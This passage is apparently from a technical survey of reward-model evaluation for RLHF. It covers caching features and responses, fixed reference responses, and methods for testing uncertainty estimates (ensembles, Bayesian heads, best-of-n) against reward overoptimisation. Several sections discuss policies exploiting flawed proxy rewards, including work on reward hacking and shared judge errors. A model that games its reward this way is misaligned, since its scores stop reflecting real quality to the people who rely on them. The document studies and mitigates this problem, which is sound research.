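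The study's results show why a reader needs the trajectories as well as the code. The model, gpt-4o-mini, runs on OpenAI's servers, and when Kaplanski ran the same prompt twice without inserting anything, the two runs ended in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time. A reader who reran the code would get many different trajectories and couldn't tell an error in the analysis from sampling variation. With the stored trajectories, a reader can repeat the analysis exactly or change it. For example, Kaplanski attributes about half of one apparent drop in the results to the step that assigned texts to groups, and a reader with the trajectories can try assigning them differently.

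Code and seeds can fail to reproduce a result for trivial reasons. *LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that give rewards or choose moves in games. One of its short experiments computed evaluation seeds from Python's hash of the opponent's name. Python changes such hashes each time it starts unless the user sets the `PYTHONHASHSEED` variable, and the team had no record of its value. The same command can therefore produce different games, so Luan and colleagues regard the archived games as the reproducible result.

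A hosted model can also become unavailable. A provider withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast from its public interface before Quan and colleagues had finished their tests. Their results for it cover 4,602 of 5,021 items and leave out one of the six datasets completely. The code is public, but nobody can use it to produce the missing results.

A team can't always publish its cached responses. Quan and colleagues point out that a record's presence in their collection doesn't give others permission to redistribute it, and one of their sources requires its 1,473 responses to stay encrypted. The team can still publish checksums and scores, which let others with access to the data check that they have the same responses.

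### Fixed reference responses

A reference response can be the opponent in a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the method's response. It can also be the baseline for a reward model's score:

$$\Delta(x,y) = r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The baseline is useful because preference data leave the level of the rewards undetermined separately for every prompt. Take any function $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to the reward, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. For a pair of responses to the same prompt,

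$$r'(x,y_w) - r'(x,y_l) = r(x,y_w) + c(x) - r(x,y_l) - c(x) = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference, so $r$ and $r'$ predict the same probability for every comparison and fit the data equally well. The starting weights and training details determine which version a reward model learns. Shifting all scores so that human-written summaries average 0, as Huang and colleagues do, removes one constant for the whole dataset but leaves the differences in $c(x)$ between prompts. Subtracting the reference response's score for each prompt removes $c(x)$, because both scores include it.

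The constant matters when a calculation combines several reward models. Suppose one model gives a response 3 and the reference response 1, and another gives them 8 and 6. Both models prefer the response by 2 points, which means a probability of about 0.88. But the raw scores of 3 and 8 have a variance of 6.25, so a method that subtracts $\lambda\sigma^2$ with $\lambda = 0.1$ would subtract 0.625 even though the models agree on the preference. The differences from the reference score are both 2, so their variance is 0.

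The fixed score of −1 for unfinished responses has a similar problem, because how harsh it is depends on $c(x)$. If the team uses $\Delta$ instead, −1 means one point worse than the reference response on every prompt.

Some results don't depend on $c(x)$. If one reward model scores methods A and B on the same prompts, $c(x)$ cancels when the team subtracts one average score from the other. It also doesn't affect the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, because it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, and normalising the probabilities cancels that factor.

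The reference responses must be the same for both methods. If A and B each draw their own, the difference between their scores is

$$\Delta_A - \Delta_B = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B) - \big[r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref},A}) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref},B})\big]$$

With a shared reference response, the term in brackets is 0. If both references are new samples from the same policy, the term averages out over many prompts but adds noise. Suppose the rewards of such samples have a standard deviation of 1 on each prompt. Over 100 prompts, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 0.14, which would hide a true gain of 0.1. Over 2,000 prompts, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03.

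More prompts don't help if the references come from policies of different quality. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's responses score 1 point higher than its references, while B's score only 0.5 points higher than its own. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 73% of its comparisons and B wins 62%, a gap of 11 percentage points caused entirely by the difference in references.

A single stored response may be unusually good or bad for its prompt. Both methods are compared against the same response, so this doesn't directly favour either, but a reference that is too weak can push both win rates close to 100% and leave little room for a difference. The team could store four references per prompt and average over them. It should choose them before seeing any results and rescore them whenever it changes the reward model, because $c(x)$ cancels only if both scores come from the same reward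 model.

### Reward-model features

Nearly all of a reward model's computing time goes to the large network that turns a prompt and response into features, and very little goes to the head that turns those features into a score. A team that tests many heads can therefore run the network once, store the features and train each head on them.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, argue that this would make reward-model research cheaper and easier to reproduce. They take their vectors, called embeddings, from Gemma 2B, a general language model rather than a trained reward model, but the caching works in the same way. Their experiments had these steps:

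1. Three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) wrote ten responses to each of 40,000 training prompts, and 500 to each of 2,000 test prompts. They did this for two tasks, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.
2. An existing reward model scored the responses, and its scores served as the gold reward.
3. Gemma 2B turned every prompt and response into a vector of 2,048 numbers, which the researchers stored with the gold reward.
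4. A program chose pairs of training responses and simulated annotators who picked the wrong one in about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of cases.
5. A small reward model trained on the vectors, and the researchers tested how well it ranked the stored test responses.

The small model was either LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, or a three-layer neural network with fewer than 600,000 parameters. The table gives the time to train on 10,000 samples and evaluate on 4,000, without the one-time cost of computing the embeddings:

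| Reward model | CPU | Tesla V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on embeddings | 8 seconds | – |
| Three-layer network on embeddings | 28 seconds | 33 seconds |
| GPT-2 on text | more than 2 hours | 879 seconds |
| Gemma 2B on text, fine-tuned with LoRA | – | 4,755 seconds |

LoRA is a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

The savings are even larger in evaluation. A best-of-500 test on three language models, two tasks and 2,000 prompts requires scores for 6 million responses. Sun and colleagues estimate that a reward model with 2 billion parameters needs more than 100 hours on a V100 to score them, and a researcher has to repeat this for every new reward model. With stored embeddings, scoring the million test responses for one language model and one task usually takes less than a minute.

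To show what the speed makes possible, they repeated earlier research on whether an ensemble of reward models reduces overoptimisation. They averaged the predictions of ten models and ran each of 240 settings five times, training 12,000 models in total. The settings combined two types of small model, two tasks, three language models, four error rates and five amounts of data. The LightGBM models took 4.9 hours and the neural networks 17.3 hours, on one server with 128 processor cores and no GPU. Ensembles did better than single models, as the earlier papers had found, but the advantage shrank when the annotators made few errors.

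This confirms the earlier conclusion in a new setup rather than repeating the original runs. The annotators were simulated, the small models only chose among stored responses, and nobody trained a policy on their scores.

Training on cached embeddings is faster but can be less accurate. The embedding-based models beat the GPT-2 reward model in every setting and matched the fine-tuned Gemma 2B on harmlessness. On helpfulness they did worse than Gemma 2B, which gained more from additional and cleaner data. The cached set-up is therefore good for comparing many ideas about heads, losses or noisy labels, but a team should test the best one again with a fine-tuned reward model.

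Generation produces embeddings without extra computation only if the model that writes the responses also supplies the embeddings. Sun and colleagues also describe embeddings as a by-product of generation, but in their own experiments Gemma 2B had to read the two larger models' responses in a separate pass.

### Storage and the frozen backbone

The space that features need is the number of responses times the length of the vector times the bytes per value. Consider 25,000 prompts with 500 responses each, or 12.5 million responses, and a reward model with 4,096 features in half precision, which takes 2 bytes per value:

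$$12{,}500{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 102.4 \text{ GB}$$

This fits on an ordinary disk but not in the memory of most computers, so the training program has to read it in parts. It would take 205 GB in 32-bit precision. Storing a vector for every token instead of one per response would take about 5.4 TB if each response had 53 tokens. The token IDs of the same responses take only 2.65 GB. If space runs out, the team should delete the features and keep the token IDs.

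Stored features stay correct only while the backbone, the network that produced them, stays frozen. Reward-model training usually updates the backbone as well as the head, so the stored features are out of date after the first step. LoRA has the same effect because the weights it adds change what the network computes, even though the original weights stay the same.

When the policy changes, the stored features of old responses remain correct, because they depend only on the reward model and the text. But the new policy will write different responses, and the team has to run the backbone on those.

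### A cache key and the changes that invalidate it

A cache key is the name under which a program stores a result and looks it up again. It should depend on everything that affects the result. For reward-model features, a program could compute it like this:

```python
key = sha256(canonical_json({
    "input_ids": ids,         # after template and truncation
    "model": "org/reward-model",
    "revision": SHA,          # full commit hash
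    "adapter": None,          # or the checksum of LoRA weights
    "layer": "last",
    "pooling": "end_marker",  # where the vector is read
    "precision": "bfloat16",
    "extractor": 3,           # raise when this code changes
}))
```

Here `canonical_json` stands for a function that always writes the fields in the same order, so equal settings give equal keys. If any field changes, the key changes too, so the program doesn't find the old entry and computes a new one. The old entry stays available for checking the earlier results.

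| Change | Why the old features no longer apply | Field that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The same text becomes different tokens | `input_ids` |
| Chat template | The network reads different text around the response | `input_ids` |
| Weights | The network computes a different function | `revision`, `adapter` |
| Layer | Each layer produces a different vector | `layer` |
| Pooling | The vector at the end marker differs from the average over all tokens | `pooling` |
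| Precision | Rounding changes the values slightly | `precision` |

Changing the layer or pooling method is particularly dangerous because the new vectors usually have the same length as the old ones, so a program that mixes them will run without an error. The key doesn't need separate fields for the tokenizer and template because the program applies both before computing the key from the token IDs. If it computed the key from the raw text instead, the key would have to include the tokenizer and template commits.

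A key can also contain too much. Cochran's program blocked a harmless repeat because an unused field had changed the configuration's hash. Luan and colleagues found that a published data file was not byte-identical to the original because of the file paths it contained, although all its records matched. A missing field can make the cache return the wrong vector without warning, whereas an extra one only wastes some computing time, so when in doubt a team should include the field but leave out file paths, dates and the computer's name.

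Batch size and GPU type can change the last digits of a feature vector, as they do with logits, but including them in the cache key would make the cache almost useless on other machines. It is better to compute each vector once and give every method the same copy. The team can then occasionally recompute 100 random entries and check that they match the cached values within a small tolerance, which would also reveal code changes missing from the key.

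### Missing and wrong entries

A program also needs a rule for missing cache entries. Before training, Luan and colleagues had the language model GLM-5.3-Flash score 9,954 Connect Four moves. The training program would not start if the cache file was missing or altered. It looked up each score by the exact position, move and player. If it found no entry, it gave the move no extra reward rather than using the score of a similar position. It still gave the ordinary reward for winning or losing, and it counted the miss.

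Little of the intended reward reached the learner. A small neural network found a cached entry in 34.23% of its 717,409 lookups, and a system based on the language model Qwen2.5-3B found one in 42.85% of its 5,906. In an earlier experiment with another cache, 19.69% of lookups found an entry, but many of the stored scores were 0, so only 0.93% of lookups produced any extra reward. Without these counts, a researcher might have concluded that rewards from a language model don't help, even though the learner had hardly received any.

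Hit rates also depend on the method, because each policy reaches different positions. Two methods that share a cache can therefore receive different amounts of reward. In RLHF, a new policy will rarely repeat a stored response word for word, so looking up rewards by exact match rarely helps during training. Exact matching works well for a fixed set of test responses, where every response should already have a cached reward and the program should stop if one is missing.

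An intact cache can still hold wrong values. Luan and colleagues recomputed the checksums of all 9,954 entries, and every one matched. But when they compared the scores with the rules of good play, only 79.79% pointed in the right direction. Of 3,444 avoidable mistakes, 556 had a positive score. Such errors can do serious damage if they are common enough. In a separate test with a rule-based reward, reversing its sign cut the learner's wins from 84 of 180 games to 5.

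The rules also needed correcting. People who reviewed sample positions found that the first version mislabelled some defensive moves and counted already lost positions as the player's mistakes. Luan and colleagues rewrote the rules and rechecked all 9,954 stored scores without calling the model again.

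## Why do matched generations isolate the quality of an uncertainty estimate?

If two training methods use different uncertainty estimates and one scores higher, the difference may come from the estimates or from the responses that each policy wrote. Scoring both estimates on matched generations, where the responses are the same, separates these causes. Any remaining difference comes from the estimates if the mean reward and the gold reward are also the same. The result holds only for the chosen responses, and a different set can reverse it.

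### Splitting a difference in scores

Let $Q(u,D)$ be the score of uncertainty estimate $u$ on a set of responses $D$. The score could be the correlation between the uncertainty and the reward model's actual errors, or the average gold reward of the responses that a program selects with the help of $u$. Method A has the estimate $u_A$, and its policy wrote the responses $D_A$. Method B has $u_B$ and $D_B$. Adding and subtracting $Q(u_B,D_A)$ splits the difference between the two methods into two parts:

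$$Q(u_A,D_A) - Q(u_B,D_B) = \big[Q(u_A,D_A) - Q(u_B,D_A)\big] + \big[Q(u_B,D_A) - Q(u_B,D_B)\big]$$

The first bracket compares the two estimates on the same responses, so it measures the difference in their quality. The second uses the same estimate on different responses, so it measures the difference between the policies. If the team scores both estimates on $D_A$, the second bracket becomes $Q(u_B,D_A) - Q(u_B,D_A) = 0$.

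Matching also reduces noise, because a hard prompt lowers both scores. Suppose each estimate's score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. If the two scores are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41. If their correlation is 0.9, that standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}$, or 0.45, and the team needs a tenth as many prompts for the same precision.

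### Ensembles and the Bayesian linear head

An ensemble consists of $K$ reward models that learn from the same preference data with different seeds, and sometimes with different random samples of the data. Its mean and standard deviation for a response are

$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_k-\mu)^2}$$

where $r_k$ is the reward from member $k$. If the data determine the reward of a response well, the members should agree on it. If they don't, the reward depends more on each member's starting weights and data order, and the members may disagree.

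A Bayesian linear head needs only one model, whose network stays frozen. The reward is $\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the vector of reward-model features and $\theta$ is a vector of weights. Ordinary training finds one best $\theta$. The Bayesian method instead estimates how widely $\theta$ could vary and still fit the data. It starts by assuming that every weight follows a normal distribution around 0 with variance $1/\alpha$. After training, it approximates the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ by a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$, where

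$$H = \alpha I + \sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses in training pair $i$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$ depends on the predicted probability $p_i$ of the recorded choice, so pairs with $p_i$ near 1/2 count most. Like some earlier work, *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of four uncertainty methods, leaves out $w_i$ so that a program can add new pairs to $H$ without recomputing the old ones.

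Each pair adds to $H$ along the direction in which its two responses differ. If many pairs differ in a direction, $H$ is large there and the uncertainty is small. For example, with two features and a diagonal $H$ with entries 100 and 4, the uncertainty is $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ for a response with features $(1,0)$ and $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ for one with features $(0,1)$, because the data contain less information about the second feature. For 4,096 features, $H$ takes up only about 67 MB in 32-bit precision, so the method needs few computing resources if the team has already stored the features.

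### The uncertainty of a margin

Because preference data leave the level of the rewards for each prompt undetermined, the uncertainty about a single reward includes uncertainty about that level. A fixed reference response removes this part, as it removes the level itself from the score. With features $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference, the margin and its uncertainty are

$$\Delta = \theta^\top(z - z_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad u_\Delta = \sqrt{(z-z_{\mathrm{ref}})^\top H^{-1}(z-z_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

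Suppose the second feature describes only the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt. No training pair differs in this feature, and its entry in $H$ is just $\alpha$, say 0.04. The entry for the first feature is still 100. For a response with features $(1,1)$ and a reference with features $(0,1)$,

$$u = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{1}{0.04}} \approx 5.0, \qquad u_\Delta = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}} = 0.1$$

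Almost all of the uncertainty of 5.0 is about the prompt, and this part would also hide differences between responses. A response with features $(2,1)$ has twice the margin uncertainty of the response with features $(1,1)$, 0.2 instead of 0.1, but its plain uncertainty is only 0.003 higher.

The program has to subtract the feature vectors before it computes the uncertainty. The reference's uncertainty is 5.0, so subtracting one uncertainty from the other would give about 0.001, and adding them would give 10. For an ensemble, the program subtracts the reference's score within each member and then takes the standard deviation of the $K$ margins.

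### Three ways to use the uncertainty

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining an ensemble's rewards into one number. The mean rule ignores disagreement. The worst-case rule takes the lowest reward from any member. The variance-penalised rule subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance from the mean. The table applies all three rules to two invented responses. Four of the five members give response 1 a reward of 4 and the fifth gives it 0, while all five give response 2 a reward of 2.5.

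| Rule | Formula | Response 1 | Response 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\mu$ | 3.20 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Worst case | $\min_k r_k$ | 0 | 2.50 | 2 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$ | 2.94 | 2.50 | 1 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | $\mu - \lambda\sigma^2$ | 1.92 | 2.50 | 2 |

These figures use a variance calculated by dividing by $K$, as Coste and colleagues do, whereas *RewardUQ* divides by $K-1$. With five members, dividing by $K$ makes the variance 20% smaller, so a $\lambda$ of 0.5 has the same effect as a $\lambda$ of 0.4 when dividing by $K-1$. Two papers that report the same $\lambda$ may therefore have used different penalties.

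Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special cases or approximations of a single formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-r_k/\beta}\Big)$$

$\tilde r$ is the expected reward when an adversary can shift probability towards the more pessimistic members but incurs a penalty, set by $\beta$, for doing so. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches 0, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest reward. If the rewards are normally distributed, $\tilde r$ equals $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

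The rewards of response 1 are far from normally distributed, and a strong variance penalty works badly for it. With $\lambda = 2$, its penalised reward is −1.92, which is lower than any member's reward. The exact formula with the matching $\beta$ of 0.25 gives 0.40.

A Bayesian linear head has no lowest member, but a team can use a lower confidence bound, the mean minus a multiple of $u$. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that a policy chosen with the most likely reward can fail, while a pessimistic estimate of this kind leads to a nearly optimal policy if the data cover the relevant responses well enough. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, tested lower confidence bounds in best-of-n. In most cases, the answers selected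 with the bounds had a higher gold reward than those selected without them.

### Why the means must match

All the penalised rewards above depend on the mean as well as the uncertainty. If method A uses an ensemble and method B a single linear head, they may select different responses just because their means differ. The ensemble could perform better because averaging five models gives a better mean, even if its uncertainty is useless. To test only the uncertainties, the team gives both methods the same mean $\mu$ and compares $\mu - \lambda_A\sigma_A^2$ with $\mu - \lambda_B\sigma_B^2$.

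Using one model's mean to compare both uncertainty estimates can put the other method at a disadvantage, because each estimate describes the uncertainty of its own model's mean. A team can therefore run the comparison twice, once with each mean. If the same estimate performs better both times, the choice of mean doesn't explain the result.

The two uncertainties may also have different scales. If $\sigma_B$ is always twice $\sigma_A$, they contain the same information, but the penalty is four times as large for B when $\lambda$ is the same. The team should choose $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ separately, with the same number of trials for each, on prompts it doesn't use for the final test.

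### The best-of-n estimator

Best-of-n is a convenient test because it needs no training. Coste and colleagues measure it with an estimator from earlier work, which calculates the result for any $n$ from one stored set of $N$ responses. This is more efficient than drawing new samples for every test and looking up the gold reward of each winner, which uses each set of samples only once.

The program sorts the $N$ responses by penalised reward, from lowest to highest, and considers every possible subset of $n$. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ of them. The response at rank $i$ wins in a subset if it is in the subset and the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it. This happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ subsets, so the average gold reward of the winners is

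$$\hat G_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; g_{(i)}$$

where $g_{(i)}$ is the gold reward of the response at rank $i$. If the policy generated the $N$ responses independently, every subset is a fair sample of $n$ responses, so the estimator is unbiased. Ties need a fixed rule, such as the order of the response identifiers.

Consider four responses, a, b, c and d, with proxy rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gold rewards 1, 2, 3 and 0. The proxy reward matches the gold reward for the first three but is far too high for d. For best-of-2 there are $\binom{4}{2} = 6$ pairs, and the weight at rank $i$ is $(i-1)/6$. Estimate A leads to a penalty of 3.5 on d only, and estimate B leads to a penalty of 3 on a only. The table shows the gold reward of each response in brackets.

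| Rank | Weight | No penalty | Estimate A: 3.5 off d | Estimate B: 3 off a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0 | a (1) | d (0) | a (1) |
| 2 | 1/6 | b (2) | a (1) | b (2) |
| 3 | 2/6 | c (3) | b (2) | c (3) |
| 4 (highest) | 3/6 | d (0) | c (3) | d (0) |
| Expected gold reward | | 8/6 = 1.33 | 14/6 = 2.33 | 8/6 = 1.33 |

Without a penalty, d wins half of the pairs and adds nothing to the expected gold reward. Estimate A lowers d's penalised reward to 0.5, so d never wins, and the expected gold reward rises from 1.33 to 2.33. Estimate B lowers a's reward from 1 to −2, but a was already last, so the order stays the same. The responses, proxy rewards and gold rewards are the same in every column, so the whole gain of 1.00 comes from estimate A.

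The size of the penalty affects the result only by changing the ranking. If the penalty on d were 1.5, d's reward would be 2.5, still above those of a and b but below that of c, and the expected gold reward would be 1.83.

### Another pool can reverse the ranking

Now suppose that estimate A is high for very long responses and estimate B is high for responses with unusual formatting. Response d is long and a has unusual formatting. A different policy writes four other responses, e, f, g and h, with proxy rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gold rewards 1, 2, 0 and 4. This time h is long but excellent, and g has unusual formatting and is worthless. Estimate A leads to a penalty of 3.5 on h, and estimate B to a penalty of 3 on g. The same estimator gives these expected gold rewards:

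| Selection | Pool a–d | Pool e–h |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Estimate A | 2.33 | 0.83 |
| Estimate B | 1.33 | 2.83 |

Estimate A is better by 1.00 on the first pool and worse by 2.00 on the second. If method A's policy wrote the first pool and method B's policy wrote the second, a comparison of the two complete methods gives $2.33 - 2.83 = -0.50$. The decomposition splits this as follows:

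$$-0.50 = \underbrace{(2.33 - 1.33)}_{\text{estimates, on } D_A} + \underbrace{(1.33 - 2.83)}_{\text{responses, with } u_B}$$

Method B is ahead, although estimate A is better on the first pool. If the team scores the estimates on $D_B$, estimate B is better. Both results are correct because the quality of an estimate depends on the errors in the pool.

When two trained policies are available, the team should therefore score both estimates on both sets of responses. $D_A$ may make estimate A look worse than it is. Method A trained its policy to avoid responses with a high $\sigma_A$, so the remaining errors in $D_A$ are often ones that estimate A fails to detect. Responses from the starting policy don't have this problem, but they include few of the strange ones that heavy optimisation produces.

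*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) illustrates both a matched comparison and its dependence on the pool. Its method, caution, trains a small network to predict a frozen reward model's internal features for typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so its error serves as the uncertainty estimate. The paper compares caution with random network distillation, an older method that trains a network to predict the outputs of a random, untrained network instead.

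Caution and random network distillation, two methods of estimating uncertainty, used the same reward model to select from the same sets of up to 512 answers to grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. With no weight on the uncertainty, both selected a correct answer 71.2% of the time, as they should when the answers and the mean reward are the same. At the best weights tried, caution reached 81.0% and random network distillation 74.9%. The 6.1-point difference comes from the uncertainty estimates.

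On three benchmarks, Yu and colleagues also compared selecting responses by reward, by low uncertainty and by a combination of both. They trained the small network only on responses to GSM8K problems. The table shows the accuracy with 512 responses per prompt.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Low uncertainty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
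| Reward and uncertainty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

Combining the reward with the uncertainty estimate works slightly better than using uncertainty alone on GSM8K, but uncertainty alone works better on the other two. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model is so misleading that giving it any weight makes the selection worse. Low uncertainty alone also selects good answers on GSM8K, which suggests that the estimate does more than detect the reward model's errors. It favours typical answers, and typical answers to maths problems may be correct more often.

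### Best-of-n and PPO in the study by Coste and colleagues

Coste and colleagues tested the three ensemble rules in best-of-n, where every method scored the same responses, and in PPO, where each method had its own policy. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the gold reward came from a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained five smaller reward models on the same preferences with different seeds, once with correct labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

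For best-of-n, the researchers generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the proxy and gold reward models, which took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. They could then test the mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rules by using the same scores to re-rank the same responses. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules beat the average single model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, only the mean rule eventually led to overoptimisation.

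Comparing the mean rule with the variance penalty isolates the effect of the uncertainty because the responses, gold rewards, ensemble and mean are all the same. The comparison shows that the ensemble's variance is useful for selecting among these responses, but not whether another uncertainty estimate would work better, since all the rules use the same ensemble.

In the PPO experiments, each policy was trained with a different rule, and the policies soon produced different kinds of responses. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew to about 2.5 times its initial value under the mean rule, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards responses whose scores varied more between members. The final gold rewards therefore include the second bracket of the decomposition as well as the first.

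The conservative rules still reduced overoptimisation in PPO, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated the rest. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty of 0.2, which also lowered the final gold reward. These results are good evidence that the complete methods work, but the team also chose the best KL penalty for each method in the main comparison, so the runs differed in more than the uncertainty.

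*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also trains a separate policy for each method. It compares two kinds of reward ensemble with a single-model uncertainty estimate that needs less compute. Its proposed method also uses reference responses, which could improve a policy on their own, so the study includes ordinary PPO with reference responses and the proposed method without them. These controls separate the effect of the reference responses from that of the uncertainty estimate, but the different uncertainty estimates still don't score the same responses.

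### How well does disagreement predict error?

An uncertainty estimate can also be tested directly, by checking whether the reward model makes larger errors where the estimated uncertainty is higher. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensembles this way in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, before Coste and colleagues used them in RLHF, and found only a weak connection between uncertainty and error.

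The first experiment used active learning, in which the model selects comparisons for labelling. If the ensemble's disagreement shows where the model lacks data, labelling those comparisons should help more than labelling random ones. The program repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries and selected the most uncertain pair for labelling, until it had 4,096 labels. Over five seeds, neither disagreement nor any other criterion did significantly better than random choice.

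This could have happened even with a good uncertainty estimate, for example if all the pairs were equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore tested the estimate itself:

1. They trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated it as an oracle, a source of correct preference probabilities.
2. They drew new labels from the oracle's probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data.
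3. For each test pair, they measured the error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's.
4. They calculated the rank correlation between this error and the variance among the ensemble members. A value of 1 would mean that the variance puts the pairs in exactly the order of their errors.

The correlation was about 0.25 with three members and reached a maximum of 0.36 with 42. Even that maximum accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the errors. The ensembles' average predictions were well calibrated, so when they gave a summary a 70% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 70% of the time. A reward model can therefore predict preferences reliably overall while giving poor information about where its errors are.

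Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar, because all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the new final layer and the sample of training data. They tested one task, summarisation, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

The weak correlation is compatible with the good results of Coste and colleagues. A correlation gives every test pair equal weight, but best-of-n with a large $n$ depends mostly on the few highest-rated responses. An estimate that detects only the most overrated responses can improve the selection a lot and still have a low correlation with error over the whole pool. The pools also differ, since Gleave and Irving used pairs from existing datasets, while Coste and colleagues searched through 12,500 responses for the ones their reward models rated highest.

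### Errors that all members share

Disagreement can't reveal an error that every member makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the error of judge $j$ as $e_j = c + v_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ judges and $v_j$ belongs to one judge. If these parts are independent and all $v_j$ have the same variance,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(v)$$

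where $\bar e$ is the error of the average score and the disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores for one response. With five judges and a variance of 1 for each part, the error variance is 1.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. If the variance of the common part rises to 4, the error variance rises to 4.2, but the disagreement remains 0.8. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone can never reveal the common part, so any test of an uncertainty estimate needs an outside measure of quality.

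The gold judge has to be good enough to expose the proxy's errors. In the worked example, suppose the gold judge has the same weakness as the proxy and gives d a 4 instead of a 0. The expected gold reward without a penalty is then 3.33, and the useful penalty on d seems to lower it to 2.33. Giving both estimates the same responses would not correct this mistake. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, an estimate that scores higher with one gold judge could easily score lower with the other.

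A matched experiment used exact answers to maths problems as the gold reward. It had up to 32 stored answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, with published SHA-256 checksums of the data. Every combination of five judges scored the same answers. On the 120 test problems, the plain average of all five judges selected 12 correct answers and the uncertainty-penalised rule selected 13, a difference far too small to favour either rule. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to find, and a stronger model might have given a clearer result.

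### *RewardUQ*: four estimates on the same data

Most papers that use reward uncertainty adopt one estimate and report how well the final policy performs. *RewardUQ*, from ETH Zurich, instead compares four common estimates on the same preference data without training a policy on their rewards:

| Method | How it gets an uncertainty | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| ENS-MLP | Standard deviation across 20 heads | Small two-layer networks on frozen features |
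| ENS-LoRA | Standard deviation across 8 models | Separate LoRA weights and a linear head for each |
| MCD-DPO | Standard deviation across 20 random dropout masks | One language model, trained with DPO, whose probabilities imply a reward |
| BAY-LIN | $u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$ | One linear head on frozen features |

The training loss for the two ensembles has two additional terms. The first term keeps each member close to its own random starting weights, so that the members remain diverse. The second keeps the members' rewards centred on 0, so that differences in their average reward don't count as disagreement.

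The team chose the settings for each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training pairs. It then trained the methods on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and tested every method on RewardBench. The starting models were general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. ENS-LoRA and MCD-DPO need more computation, so the team tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

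For every response, each method gives an interval $r \pm \beta u$, where $\beta$ is now a scaling factor. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses in a pair don't overlap. Good estimates are confident when the prediction is right and unconfident when it is wrong. *RewardUQ* combines these counts in a ranking score:

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}$$

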